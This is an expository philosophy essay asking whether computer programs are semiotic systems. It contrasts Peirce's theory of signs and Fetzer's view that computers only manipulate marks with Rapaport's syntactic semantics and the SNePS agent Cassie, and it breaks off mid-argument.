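# Are computer programs semiotic systems? Signs, meaning and the case for strong AI

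## Signs, marks and strong AI

Semiotics is the study of signs, which include words, pictures, gestures, symptoms and anything else that can stand for something other than itself. A semiotic system is a system for which something can stand for something else in some respect. People are semiotic systems because they can take smoke as a sign of fire, or the word "horse" as a sign of horses. Philosophers disagree about whether computers are too. James Fetzer, an American philosopher, introduced his theory of semiotic systems in *Signs and minds* (1988) and has argued in later works that minds use signs while computers only move shapes around. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, responded to him in *Semiotic Systems, Computers, and the Mind*. Rapaport holds that computers can interpret signs and that a suitably programmed one could have a mind.

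The disagreement is partly about machines and partly about words. Both men start from Charles Sanders Peirce's theory of signs, in which "symbol" has a narrow technical meaning, but computer scientists use the word for something else. "Program" is even more ambiguous, because it can mean a text, a procedure, an event or a piece of equipment.

### Peirce's account of the sign

Peirce (1839–1914), an American logician and philosopher, defined the sign many times over. In a passage of about 1897, which appears in the *Collected Papers of Charles Sanders Peirce* (1994), a sign is "something which stands to somebody for something in some respect or capacity". What it stands for is its object. The sign also has an effect on the person it addresses: it creates in that person's mind an equivalent sign, or a more developed one, of the same object. Peirce called this effect the interpretant. The Stanford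 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce’s Theory of Signs* uses the example of a molehill on a lawn. The molehill is the sign, the mole is the object, and the interpretant is the gardener's understanding that there are moles about. (The gardener is the interpreter, which is a different thing from the interpretant.)

The phrase "in some respect" matters too. A molehill is a sign of moles mainly because moles make mounds of this type. Its colour depends mostly on the soil and its size on the size of the mole, and neither does much to make it a sign of moles. Peirce sometimes used the word "ground" for the respect in which a sign stands for its object. Fetzer uses it a little differently, for the relation between sign and object, whether resemblance, causation or habit.

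Peirce insisted that sign, object and interpretant form a single three-way relation that cannot be built from two-way relations. When a fire produces smoke that makes a sleeping man cough, and the fire also warms his feet, the fire, smoke and man are causally related in pairs, but the smoke is not a sign of anything for him. It becomes one when he wakes, smells it and thinks of fire, because his thought then concerns the fire by way of the smoke. Critics of machine minds can use this to argue that if a computer's work consists only of one state causing the next, a complete list of those steps will never include a sign. But a neuron-by-neuron list of what happens in a brain would not include one either. The three-way relation may hold in both cases or in neither, and Peirce's point about pairs does not by itself establish which.

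The interpretant is also a sign of the object, so it can have its own interpretant, which can have another, and so on. In his early work, Peirce accepted that such chains have no end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later came to think of them as tending towards an ideal end point, a complete understanding of the object.

Peirce's texts give evidence both for and against requiring the "somebody" to be a person. He once reserved the word "sign" for cases with a mental interpretant, and used "representamen" for a possible wider class. His example was a sunflower that, by turning towards the sun, became able to reproduce another sunflower that turned in the same way. He then added that thought is "the chief, if not the only, mode of representation". In 1908, he defined the interpretant as an effect "upon a person" but immediately called those words a "sop to Cerberus",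 included because he despaired of making his broader conception understood. Rapaport quotes this remark to justify letting a computer be the "somebody". The remark does leave that possibility open, but Peirce was not discussing computers, and his broader conception may not be broad enough to include them.

Peirce sorted signs by how they connect with their objects. An icon resembles its object, as a portrait resembles its sitter. An index has a real connection with its object. A weathercock, for example, shows the direction of the wind because the wind turns it. A symbol depends on a convention, rule or habit. The word "man" doesn't look or sound like a man, and no particular man produces it, but English speakers have acquired the habit of taking it to mean men.

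Most actual signs belong to more than one type. A photograph is an icon because it looks like its subject, but Peirce pointed out that it is also an index, because light from the subject physically caused the likeness. He also counted algebraic equations as icons, although their letters are conventional, because the arrangement of the letters shows the relations among the quantities. A reader can discover new truths about the quantities by inspecting and rearranging the formula.

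### What computer scientists call a symbol

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI research, used the word "symbol" quite differently in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, published as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). Their symbols are physical patterns that can occur as parts of larger structures called "expressions". A physical symbol system is a machine that contains a changing collection of these expressions, together with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them.

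Two further notions connect the expressions with other things. An expression *designates* an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The system can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. The clearest cases come from list processing, a programming technique that Newell and Simon helped to invent in 1956. An entry in one list might be the memory address of another list, which let the machine reach the second list and work on it. Colleagues used to ask Newell and Simon where the actual data were, and were puzzled to hear that there were only symbols that designated other symbol structures.

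Newell and Simon added several requirements, including that any symbol may designate any expression and that the system can hold an essentially unlimited number of expressions. General-purpose computers come close to meeting all of them. Their physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that a large enough system of this kind can be organised to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, people included, will turn out on analysis to be such a system. They offered this as an empirical claim that could prove false. Fetzer took the hypothesis as his starting point in 1988 because it puts people and computers in one class, and he wants to separate them.

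Designation, like Peirce's sign relation, involves three items, in this case an expression, an object and a system. But the system's role is to gain access to the object, and the definition includes no further sign through which the system takes the expression to stand for the object in some respect. Newell and Simon also count a processor as interpreting an instruction when it executes it, whereas for Peirce interpreting means arriving at an interpretant. This difference is somewhat smaller under a 1906 text in which Peirce allowed an interpretant to be a feeling or an exertion as well as a sign, since executing an instruction looks something like an exertion. But the exertion would still have to be a response to the object by way of the sign, and mere execution does not guarantee that.

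Newell and Simon use "symbol" more broadly than Peirce, for whom it is one of three kinds of sign. They apply it to any pattern the machine can use in the right way, whatever links the pattern to what it designates. A memory address is arbitrary, like Peirce's symbols, but it leads to its location through the machine's wiring, which is closer to how an index works.

For these reasons Fetzer and Rapaport often speak of "marks" instead. A mark is a shape or state that a person or machine can recognise and manipulate, considered apart from any meaning. A survey chapter, *Philosophy of AI* (2025), notes that a computer's switches in the pattern 1010110 could represent the letter "V", the number 86, a shade of light grey or a shade of green, depending on the conventions in use. The mark is the same in every case. Unlike "symbol", the word "mark" leaves open whether the pattern means something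 to somebody, or even to the machine.

### Strong and weak AI

The terms "strong AI" and "weak AI" come from the philosopher John Searle, who defined them in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). According to weak AI, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state and test their hypotheses more precisely. Searle had no objection to that. According to strong AI, "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" that literally understands things and has other cognitive states, and the program thereby explains human cognition. Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules for shapes he does not understand, targets both claims of strong AI.

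Strong AI goes further than the physical symbol system hypothesis. Newell and Simon defined general intelligent action as behavior that suits a system's ends and adapts to its surroundings. One could accept that a computer can behave this way and still deny that it understands anything. The successes of AI systems are therefore good evidence for the sufficiency half of their hypothesis, at least when those systems are physical symbol systems, but much less direct evidence for strong AI.

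Searle held that only a machine could think, and he counted brains as machines of a special kind. He was therefore not sceptical about machines in general, but complained that strong AI "is not about machines but about programs". According to strong AI, the hardware does not matter, and anything that runs the right program has a mind because it runs that program.

### Four things a program can be

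That makes it important to know what a program is, but there is no settled answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes six levels, from the intention to solve a problem, through specification, algorithm, source code and machine code, to physical execution. It also reports a long argument over whether software is abstract or concrete. James Moor maintained that no program exists without some physical realisation, if only on paper, while Nurbay Irmak held that software is abstract but can begin and cease to exist. Wiggershaus (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, suggests that "program" is an umbrella term for several different things, some abstract and some concrete. Four of them are enough for the present question, and a very small program can show how they differ: if the temperature falls below 18 degrees, switch on the boiler.

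The *text* is the few lines of code in a file. A programmer can read, print or edit them, and to the programmer they are full of signs. But nothing is a sign to the text itself, just as a recipe is not a sign to the cookbook that contains it. A program in the sense of a text is therefore not a semiotic system, and neither side in the dispute needs to claim that it is.

The *abstract algorithm* is the procedure that a Python version and a C version of a program share. It has no location and nothing happens to it. Since an interpretant is an effect that a sign produces, an algorithm cannot have one. It can at most describe a process in which interpretants occur. Rapaport himself distinguishes the algorithm, as a static text or mathematical entity, from the process of executing it.

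When a laptop executes the program while someone types in figures, one mark in this *running process* leads to another, so there are at least candidates for interpretants. But nothing connects the figures with any room. The process would run the same way if the typist entered share prices instead. In Newell and Simon's terms, the marks may designate other structures inside the laptop, but not the temperature of a room. Fetzer holds that the marks stand for nothing to the machine. Rapaport thinks relations among marks inside a machine can be enough for meaning, given enough of them and the right organisation, which this tiny program does not have.

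The last case is a *machine with sensors and effectors*, here a computer wired to a thermometer and a boiler. Its readings vary with the warmth of the room, and its output changes the room. That satisfies Newell and Simon's definition of designation, and the readings have the real connection that Peirce required of an index. This doesn't settle whether they have an interpretant. An ordinary thermostat has the same connection with its room, and Searle says that people speak only metaphorically when they describe thermostats as perceiving things. Still, this case supports a "yes" better than the other three, and Rapaport is willing to limit his arguments to computers that have an interface with the external world.

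The answer to "Are computer programs semiotic systems?" can be "no" for the text and the algorithm and remain open for the process and the equipped machine. The equipped machine might also use signs while the bare process does not. That would be awkward for strong AI as Searle defined it, because the sensors and their connections with the world would then contribute something that the program alone could not.

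### The argument in dispute

Without its supporting premises, the argument that Fetzer defends and Rapaport rejects has three lines:

1. Minds are semiotic systems.
2. Programmed computers are not semiotic systems.
3. So programmed computers have no minds.

If the first premise means that everything with a mind is a semiotic system, the conclusion follows, and anyone who disagrees with it must reject a premise. Rapaport rejects the second. For the argument to have any force, the second premise must be about running processes and equipped machines, since it is trivially true of texts and algorithms. Refuting it would not show that computers have minds, however. A system might use signs in some limited way without having a mind, unless using signs is all there is to having one.

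## Fetzer's view: minds use signs, computers move marks

Fetzer's case against computer minds rests on his theory that minds are semiotic systems. His chapter in Luciano Floridi's *Blackwell Guide to the Philosophy of Computing and Information* (2004) summarizes the theory and breaks Peirce's sign relation into three relations. A causal relation links the sign with its user, since the sign has to affect the user somehow. A grounding relation links the sign with what it stands for. An interpretant relation involves the sign, its object and the user together. Fetzer calls grounding "crucial" and thinks computers lack it.

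The definition mentions neither brains nor programs. Fetzer says that any animal or inanimate machine that can use signs is a thinking thing. He therefore can't exclude computers just because they are machines. He has to find something about computers in particular that keeps them from using signs.

### Three kinds of mind

Fetzer classifies minds as iconic, indexical or symbolic, according to which of Peirce's three kinds of sign they can use.

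Fetzer gives three examples of how sensations affect behaviour. A dog barks at a bush in the wind because it mistakes the bush for a stranger. Mary rushes to the door at a knock because she thinks her friend has come. Bob slows down at a red light because he knows he should stop. Fetzer does not label them, but they seem to match the three kinds of sign: the bush resembles a stranger, a visitor causes a knock, and a red light means "stop" by convention. In each case, the behaviour depends on what the dog or person takes the thing to be.

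The three kinds also have a place in evolution. Fetzer supposes that primitive organisms had very elementary semiotic abilities, such as a single cell's sensitivity to light, which made it swim towards the light. If this helped such cells to survive and reproduce, natural selection would favour the ability, and later species came to use more signs and more kinds of sign. Fetzer therefore doesn't have to explain how minds appeared all at once, but his position on machines becomes harder to defend. If a cell that swims towards light is using a sign, why isn't a small robot that rolls towards a lamp? The relevant difference may be that only the cell's movement helps to keep it alive, but Fetzer's definition of a semiotic system doesn't mention survival.

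The same thing can be different kinds of sign. A driver can take a red light as an icon of other red lights, as an index of a faulty traffic signal, or as a symbol meaning "stop". Fetzer says the kind depends on the context, by which he means the driver's motives, beliefs, ethics, abilities and capabilities.

### Meaning as a disposition

Fetzer identifies the meaning of a sign with "the totality of possible and actual behavior" that a user might display in its presence, depending on the context. The meaning of a red light for Bob therefore includes braking when he approaches it, ignoring it when he is parked nearby, and perhaps driving through it with a badly injured passenger. It also includes what he would do in situations that never arise.

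Fetzer's *Language and mentality* (1989) reaches this view by elimination. It first considers computational accounts, which try to get from the form of expressions to their content, and finds their theory of that relation extremely implausible. The later chapter names ambiguity (one form with two meanings) and synonymy (two forms with the same meaning) as obstacles. Representational accounts do better because they explain the meanings of some words through other words, but they eventually reach words that have no further definition. A dispositional account can explain even these, because people can know how to act towards a thing without being able to define it.

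The philosopher Jerry Fodor had a different solution. He argued that a person can learn what a word applies to only if they already have some way to represent it, and that learning a first language therefore requires an innate "language of thought". Fetzer replies that the prior understanding need not be linguistic. Children suck nipples, play with balls and draw with crayons long before they know the words. They form habits of action and of mind by doing so, and for Fetzer these habits are concepts, to which words can later attach. He adds that Fodor's innate language would need the resources for "polio vaccine" and "color television" from the beginning. Fodor could respond that a child must already represent balls as alike in order to form a habit about them. Still, Fetzer has at least described how definitions could end in something other than more language.

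Meaning in this sense doesn't require a community. Fetzer imagines someone alone on a desert island who invents a system for classifying the plants and animals. Other people could learn the system, but it has meaning even if nobody ever does. Fetzer therefore can't deny that computers use signs just because they belong to no community of speakers.

Fetzer's account defines what a sign means to a sign user, but it leaves open what makes something a sign user. Having dispositions is not enough, since salt has a disposition to dissolve in water, and water means nothing to salt. A self-driving car has dispositions too. It would respond to a red light in different ways under a great many conditions, most of which it will never meet. This may seem to make the account favour machines, but some further test has to separate dispositions that involve signs from those that do not.

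### Signs, consciousness and cognition

Fetzer's test distinguishes signs from mere stimuli. A sign affects a system by virtue of its grounding, that is, because it stands for something for the system that uses it, while a mere stimulus affects a system without standing for anything for it. (Fetzer calls one user's sign a signal when another user interprets it.) He uses this distinction to explain why dreams, memory and perception are mental activities while tooth decay and free fall are not.

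Fetzer also defines consciousness and cognition in terms of signs. A system is conscious with respect to a kind of sign when it has the ability to use signs of that kind and nothing inhibits it from doing so. Someone who reads Chinese keeps that ability under a general anaesthetic, but is not conscious with respect to written Chinese because the drug stops them from using the ability. Someone who has never learned Chinese is not conscious with respect to written Chinese even when awake, though they may be conscious of the characters as shapes. Cognition is the effect that results, perhaps only with some probability, when signs and a user come into suitable causal contact.

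These definitions do not mention what consciousness feels like. David Chalmers called the question of why physical processes come with experience the "hard problem". Fetzer (2013), in *Evolving consciousness*, suggests that the evolution of consciousness may not be such a hard problem if minds are semiotic systems. That is plausible if the question is what consciousness does for an organism, because the ability to use signs is useful, but it does not explain why using them should feel like anything. If a computer did use signs and nothing inhibited it, Fetzer's definition would make it conscious with respect to them, and he could not then object that it had no feelings.

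### The static difference

Fetzer's main argument that computers do not use signs appears in the foreword to his collection *Computers and Cognition* (2001). Rapaport quotes it in full. In slightly shortened form, it goes:

1. Computers manipulate marks on the basis of their shapes, sizes and relative locations.
2. These features have causal effects on computers, but the marks do not stand for anything for those systems.
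3. Minds operate by using signs that stand for other things for them.
4. So computers are not semiotic systems.
5. So computers do not have minds.

Fetzer calls this the "static difference" between computers and minds. (A separate "dynamic difference" concerns whether thinking follows algorithms.)

Most computationalists can accept the first premise. "Shape" and "size" are not quite literal, since the marks in an electronic computer are things like voltages, but the machine does respond to physical features of marks. Fodor said much the same of the mind when he held that mental processes have access only to the formal properties of representations. Brian McLaughlin's chapter on computationalism in Floridi's guide gives the example of an AND gate, an electronic circuit that sends out current only if it receives current along both of its input wires. If current represents "true" and no current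 represents "false", the gate computes whether two statements are both true, and McLaughlin says it does so completely mindlessly.

The first half of the second premise is uncontroversial too, if "computer" means a physical machine. Fetzer points out that a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer, is an abstract object and has no effects.

The argument depends mainly on the second half of the premise. Fetzer's example is a computer that processes a tax return. It produces the right figures, but they mean nothing to it as income, deductions or taxes due. He concludes that marks can be meaningful for the users of a system without being meaningful for the system. Rapaport (1998), in *How minds can be computational systems*, quotes an earlier version, in which the marks may have meaning for the users but "are not therefore meaningful for use by that system itself". That is right,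 but it is too weak to establish the premise. The machine doesn't acquire an understanding of tax from the accountant's, but it might still have one of its own.

The 2004 chapter gives a better reason. Any finite sequence of marks has infinitely many possible interpretations, so something has to single out the intended one. If current represents "false" and no current represents "true", the AND gate, with no change to its wiring, works out whether *at least one* of two statements is true. Nothing in the gate determines whether it means "and" or "or". Similarly, the arithmetic in a tax program might serve equally well for keeping score in an elaborate game. If the machine responds only to the physical features of marks, and these fit both interpretations, then people, rather than the machine's operation, make the marks stand for income.

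This is probably the best support for the second premise, but neurons also respond to physical conditions, and one could assign many interpretations to a pattern of firing. Fetzer nevertheless holds that patterns of neural activation can function as signs. On his theory, the person's habits, which come from dealing with things, must determine what those patterns mean. The tax computer has never dealt with income or anything else its figures describe, which is a good reason to deny that they mean anything to it. But such dealings are not part of the first premise.

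Fetzer's argument uses its third premise, his theory of mind, only in the last step. If computers work only with marks, and those marks stand for nothing to them, it already follows that they are not semiotic systems. To conclude that they have no minds, Fetzer must also assume that every mind is a semiotic system. His theory fits perception, memory and ordinary thought. Headaches and vague gloom are harder to fit, because they are mental but don't obviously stand for anything. Perhaps a headache is an index of something in the body, though the sufferer need not take it as one. Even if these are counterexamples, they do little to help defenders of strong AI, who mainly want to credit computers with understanding.

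### The two triangles

Fetzer draws the same contrast in a pair of diagrams. The first is a triangle that represents a semiotic system, and the second is its counterpart for a computer, with one side missing. The 2004 versions have these parts:

| | Semiotic system | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Corners | sign, user, something the sign stands for | input, program, output |
| First side | causal relation between sign and user | causal relation between input and program |
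| Second side | interpretant relation between user and object | computational relation between program and output |
| Third side | grounding relation between sign and object | none |

The missing side is supposed to show that nothing in a computer corresponds to grounding. But the two triangles aren't comparable, because the third corner of the first is what the sign stands for, such as a fire, while the third corner of the second is the computer's output. Rapaport asks who ever said that a computer's inputs stand for its outputs. In the tax example, an input of 40,000 stands (at least for the accountant) for someone's income, and the output is the tax due on it. Nobody would expect the income figure to stand for the tax. So we can't tell from the lack of a grounding relation between input and output whether there is one between the input and the income.

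A fairer diagram would put the income at the third corner, and the question would then be what connects the figure to it. The answer depends on the kind of sign. Resemblance and causation can hold whether or not anybody notices them. Thermometer readings, for instance, already have the causal connection that grounds an index, but the computer may not take them as signs of the temperature. Rapaport suspects Fetzer's real point is that the mark may stand for the thing, but not *for the computer*. With symbols, it makes less difference whether the complaint is that the mark has no connection to the thing or that the computer doesn't take it as a sign, because the ground of a symbol is a habit of its user. If a computer has no habits of the right kind, it has no symbols of its own, and the diagram with the missing side is accurate.

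### Did Fetzer's view harden?

Fetzer concedes more to computers in *Language and mentality* than in the static-difference argument. Both appear in *Computers and Cognition*, the argument in the foreword and *Language and mentality* as a chapter first published twelve years earlier. Setzer (2001) quotes the chapter in *People Are Not Machines*, a review of the book. After observing that human beings and digital machines are different types of physical system, Fetzer writes that "so too may they qualify as different sorts of semiotic systems". If computers are semiotic systems of any sort, the first conclusion of the static-difference argument is false.

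It is easy to read too much into the earlier sentence, which is qualified by "may". Fetzer uses it to argue that people and digital machines are so different that there is little reason to think they process information in similar ways. He was also already distinguishing Newell and Simon's symbol systems from systems that use symbols in Peirce's sense. His later statements are firmer. Fetzer's *Thinking and computing* (1997) holds that computers are incapable of cognition apart from their human users. According to Rapaport, Fetzer's 1998 diagram still gave the computer an interpretant relation with its output, but by 2004 Fetzer was calling this side a "computational relation". His *Peirce and the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (2004) says that physical computers seem best viewed as mechanisms that manipulate marks or process syntax.

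So his view of digital computers hardened, at least in how he expressed it, but he remained open to the possibility that other machines could have minds. In the Blackwell chapter he writes that it should not be too surprising if artificial neural networks someday qualify as thinking things. Fetzer (2011), in *Minds and Machines*, again says that such machines might eventually have the mental capabilities of humans. He still denies that digital computers have minds, but no longer considers this the key to his argument. That argument is now about whether any artificial system could simulate the behaviour of a particular person.

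### From "do not" to "cannot"

Rapaport objects that the static-difference argument is about what computers do, but Fetzer needs a claim about what they could do. Perhaps the marks in today's computers stand for nothing to them, but the marks in a better-programmed computer would stand for something to it. Strong AI is a thesis about *appropriately* programmed computers, so even an accurate survey of existing machines could not refute it. The second premise has to be that marks cannot stand for anything to a computer, whatever its program.

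Fetzer could reply that his premise describes a kind of thing rather than its recent behaviour, just as "Whales do not breathe water" describes what whales are. This is a reasonable way to read the premise, but it gives no reason to think the premise is true.

Fetzer could give a better answer by combining his first premise with his definition of a sign. A sign affects its user because it stands for something. The marks in a digital computer affect it only because of their physical form. A new program changes which marks lead to which others, but it does not give marks any new way of having effects. So no program can turn a mark into a sign for the computer. Sensors would not help, because their readings enter the computer as more marks. Fetzer does not set out the argument in exactly this way, but it would give him the conclusion he needs, that digital computers cannot use signs.

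The difficulty is that "because" can be read strictly or loosely. On the strict reading, what a sign stands for must make a difference beyond the sign's physical effects, and brains fail that test too. When Bob sees the red light, it stimulates his retina, neurons fire and his foot moves, and the rule about stopping adds no further cause. On the loose reading, the light affects Bob because of what it stands for as long as his past dealings with traffic have shaped how he responds to it. Bob passes this test, but so could a machine whose responses had been shaped by dealings with the things its marks stand for, even if every step inside it still depended on the form of marks.

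Fetzer's other commitments favour the looser reading. He explains concepts as habits that children acquire by handling things, and he agrees with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus that minds depend on bodies that interact with the world over time. If that is what he means, the "cannot" applies to a machine that only runs a program on marks that other people supply, such as the tax computer. Running the right program would still not be enough for a mind, contrary to strong AI as Searle defined it, but his argument would not exclude a digital computer with sensors, a body and a history of learning.

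Fetzer looks to neural networks, not digital computers, for machines that might use signs, but the two are hard to separate. Setzer, who agrees with Fetzer that people are not machines, points out that so-called neural nets are algorithmic structures. Engineers usually run them as programs on digital hardware, and nearly all of today's leading AI systems are networks run this way. If such a network could use signs, a digital computer could be a semiotic system. Fetzer could reply that the computer only simulates a network, and that a real one needs physical nodes of its own. He would then have to explain why marks could stand for something to a machine with physical nodes but not to a digital computer with the same history and pattern of responses.

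## Rapaport's view: a computer can interpret its own marks

Rapaport agrees with Fetzer that computers manipulate marks on the basis of their shapes, sizes and relative locations, but he denies that this stops the marks from standing for something to the computer. He thinks that some of the marks inside a machine can be the meanings of others, and that a machine that relates the two is interpreting its own marks. He calls this theory syntactic semantics and bases it on three principles: internalism, syntacticism and recursive understanding.

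### Internalism

According to internalism, a thinking agent has direct access only to internal representatives of external objects. When someone looks at a pink ice cube, light from the cube reaches their eyes and causes neurons to fire. These firings represent something pink and cubic, though they are not pink or cubic themselves. If the person then thinks "That's a pink ice cube", more neurons fire, and the brain links the two sets of firings. A robot with a camera could build one data structure from the image and another for the thought, and link those. Neither the person nor the robot can compare its representation with the cube itself, though both can pick the cube up. Rapaport sees no significant difference between the two agents.

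He supports internalism with facts about perception. Seeing takes roughly a tenth of a second, so people are aware of an object as it was slightly earlier. Each eye also has its own view of an object, and a person can notice both views at once. He concludes that what the person perceives is not the single thing "out there". He also argues that the word "unicorn" refers to nothing in the external world, so its meaning must be a concept in the head, and he thinks it best to treat "horse" the same way.

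These considerations support the modest claim that an agent can respond to a thing only through the states the thing produces in it. They don't show that those states are what the agent perceives, or what its words mean. We see the sun as it was eight minutes ago, but we still see the sun. A person with double vision may be seeing one finger that appears to be in two places, rather than two fingers in the mind. And treating "unicorn" and "horse" alike makes the theory tidier, but it doesn't show that "horse" means something in the head.

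If Fetzer complains that a robot works only with its internal states, Rapaport can use the modest claim to reply that a brain does too. But the rest of Rapaport's theory depends on the stronger claim that what words mean to an agent is itself inside the agent.

### Syntacticism

Rapaport takes his definitions of syntax and semantics from the philosopher Charles Morris. Syntax in this wide sense is the study of how signs relate to one another, and semantics is the study of how they relate to objects. So syntax seems to need one set of things and semantics two. In "Semantics as Syntax", an article in the American Philosophical Association's *Philosophy and Computers* (2017), Rapaport argues that semantics needs only one. Suppose S is a set of marks, T is the set of their meanings, and U is a single set containing all the members of both. The relations between S and T are then relations among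 members of U. Since relations within a single set are syntax, the semantics of S is part of the syntax of U.

In Rapaport's example, some neurons fire when a person hears the word "hamburger", and others fire when the person sees one. Both firings happen in the same brain, so the link between the word and its meaning is a link among neuron firings. In a computer, data structures would take the place of these firings, so a program that only manipulates marks could connect words with their meanings.

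Any two sets can be merged in the way S and T are. If T were the set of actual hamburgers, U would contain words and hamburgers, and the relation between them would still count as syntax. Rapaport accepts this broad usage, on which even the world has a syntax. But no computer contains hamburgers, so the existence of U doesn't show what a computer can do. Internalism makes the argument relevant to computers by replacing the hamburgers in T with internal representatives of them. Someone who rejects the strong form of internalism can accept everything about the sets and still say that the machine has only connected one mark with another. Searle objected that the representatives are just more symbols. Rapaport agrees, but replies that semantics works this way in people too.

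The philosopher Jason Ford argued that Rapaport and Searle use "syntax" and "semantics" differently and are therefore at cross purposes. Rapaport (2010) replied that Ford had misunderstood him. Rapaport and Searle certainly use the words differently, but they also disagree. Rapaport says that a formal system can give its own marks meaning if it is rich enough and has some connections with the external world. Searle thinks no amount of such richness would be enough. Rapaport does not say that the shapes of the marks are themselves meanings.

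### Recursive understanding

People usually understand one thing in terms of another they already understand, such as a city in terms of a map. This can't go on forever, so there must be something they understand without reference to anything else. Rapaport says people can understand a system in terms of itself, by getting used to how its parts are related.

He illustrates this in the American Philosophical Association article with a set of unexplained marks and some rules. Anyone who has both F3(A, B) and A may write down B. Anyone who has F2(A, B) may write down A, B or both. A reader could become skilled at applying these rules without learning what the marks mean. Rapaport then reveals that F3 means "if ... then" and F2 means "and", so the system was elementary logic in a strange notation. He believes that practice alone would have led the reader to understand it. He cites a remark attributed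 to the mathematician John von Neumann: "in mathematics you don't understand things. You just get used to them."

Fetzer also needed something to stop the regress of definitions, and he chose the habits that children form by handling balls and crayons. Rapaport chooses familiarity with marks. That is plausible for logic, since a person who uses "if ... then" correctly in every inference doesn't seem to be missing much. It is less plausible for words like "truffle". Rapaport discusses a sentence in which the sculptor Bernini casts a bronze of a mastiff eating truffles. Many people follow it with only a vague idea that a mastiff is some kind of animal and that truffles are edible. Rapaport says they understand it through their own concepts, but he also reports his colleague Stuart Shapiro's suggestion that they may only think they understand. A plate of truffles would help them more than another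 definition would. (Rapaport could say that it helps by giving them new internal marks.)

Cem Bozşahin objected in 2018 that computers cannot be syntactic all the way down, because they need non-syntactic primitives to process syntax at all, and Rapaport wrote a paper in response. The objection is attractive because a basic instruction to add two numbers works because the circuits add them, without the machine having to look up what "add" means. Rapaport can perhaps accommodate this, since he suggests that his base case may be related to interpreting an instruction in terms of what its execution accomplishes inside the computer. But then the regress ends in something the machine does, which brings Rapaport closer to Fetzer's appeal to habits.

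### Computing a greatest common divisor and understanding one

Rapaport's favourite example is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others without remainder. Euclid's algorithm finds it by repeated division. For 8 and 6, it first divides 8 by 6, which leaves a remainder of 2. It then divides 6 by 2, which leaves 0. The last divisor, 2, is the answer. The method works because any number that divides both 8 and 6 also divides the remainder, so each step keeps the same common divisors while making the numbers smaller.

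Nobody has to know this to carry out the steps. A pupil who has memorised them can get the right answer without knowing what a common divisor is, and so can a calculator. In *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs*, Rapaport (2020) holds that neither human computers nor computing machines need to understand what they do.

Rapaport thinks that to understand greatest common divisors, a machine needs the procedure for computing them, information about arithmetic (including what a greatest common divisor is), and enough command of a natural language to discuss the subject. It could then say what it was computing and explain how, as a student could. It could also watch its user do the same calculation and say what the user was computing. In his later reply to Fetzer, Rapaport sets the level of understanding at that of an algebra student and says that a machine might understand the subject better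 than a student who could not fully explain it.

Albert Goldfain, a former student of Rapaport's, works out in *A Case Study in Computational Math Cognition and Embodied Arithmetic* (2007) how an agent could fully explain why 2 is the greatest common divisor of 8 and 6. It is the greatest of the divisors they share. It is a divisor of 6 because 2 times 3 is 6, and that is true because multiplication is repeated addition: 2 plus 2 is 4, plus 2 is 6. Addition is counting onwards, and the agent knows where the counting ends because it once counted two groups of two apples and got four. If someone then asks what 2 is, the agent can say that it is a number, and the greatest common divisor of 8 and 6. Goldfain calls this an idealisation. The people he has questioned informally usually stop partway and say "It just is".

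All of this fits a slower method than Euclid's algorithm and does not explain Euclid's. In the slower method, which Goldfain's preliminary program uses, one lists the divisors of 8 (1, 2, 4, 8) and of 6 (1, 2, 3, 6), finds the ones in both lists (1, 2), and picks the greatest. A machine that used Euclid's algorithm would also have to explain why the remainders can be trusted. Otherwise it would be explaining a procedure it had not followed.

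This has become more important now that language models can answer all of these questions easily. Judging by their answers, they seem to meet Rapaport's conditions for understanding greatest common divisors. But a model could have learned the explanation from textbooks and reached the result another way. Goldfain's design deals with this by having the agent record beliefs about each step as it acts, so its explanation can draw on what it actually did.

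### Cassie

That agent, Cassie, runs on SNePS, a system for representing knowledge, reasoning and acting that Shapiro, Rapaport and their colleagues developed at Buffalo. Cassie reads and replies in English, but it reasons with a semantic network, a web of nodes joined by labelled links. If Cassie reads that John is rich, it builds a node for that proposition, links it to other nodes, including one for John, and flags the proposition as something it believes. It can have a separate node for the proposition that Cassie believes John is rich. Rapaport points out that Cassie can believe the second proposition without believing the first, just as people can be wrong about their own beliefs. If two of Cassie's beliefs contradict each other, another part of SNePS detects the conflict so that one of them can be removed.

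The nodes are the marks that matter for Rapaport's theory. On his view, a node's meaning *to Cassie* is its location in the entire network. The node for John, for example, gets its meaning from its links to everything else Cassie believes about John, and about wealth, people and so on. Rapaport allows that some nodes stand for whatever in the world caused Cassie to build them, but he holds that those things are not what the nodes mean to Cassie, because Cassie has no direct access to them.

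Agents with different beliefs will therefore mean somewhat different things by the same word. Rapaport's group has a program that works out a meaning for an unfamiliar word from the surrounding text and the reader's prior beliefs, and readers with different beliefs can arrive at different meanings. Rapaport is happy with this, and prefers to speak of "a" meaning "for" a word rather than "the" meaning "of" it. The theory explains well how Cassie's beliefs affect its use of a word. It is harder to say whether a node's location in a network is enough to make it about John, rather than about somebody else with a similar place in a similar network.

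Cassie can also have a body, real or simulated. In the version Goldfain describes, a lower layer of the program handles perception and movement, and a table matches some of the nodes with perceptual values, such as the position of an object's pixels in an image. He says this does not completely solve the problem of connecting symbols with things. But it gives Cassie's arithmetic some contact with objects, which a program that only read stories would lack.

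### Is an output an interpretant?

Rapaport gives three arguments that computers are semiotic systems. One, which comes from Lorenzo Incardona, another former student, applies even to computers with no special organisation:

1. To be a semiotic system is to run a process that mediates between marks and their interpretants.
2. Algorithms describe processes that mediate between inputs and outputs.
3. Computers execute algorithms.
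4. So computers are semiotic systems.

The argument also needs the premise that outputs are interpretants of inputs. Rapaport says they are, because an algorithm converts inputs into outputs in a regular way. He adds that the interpretant belongs to whatever executes the algorithm, which here is the computer. The computer can also consult stored data as it works, so if it learns something that changes the data, it may interpret the same input differently next time.

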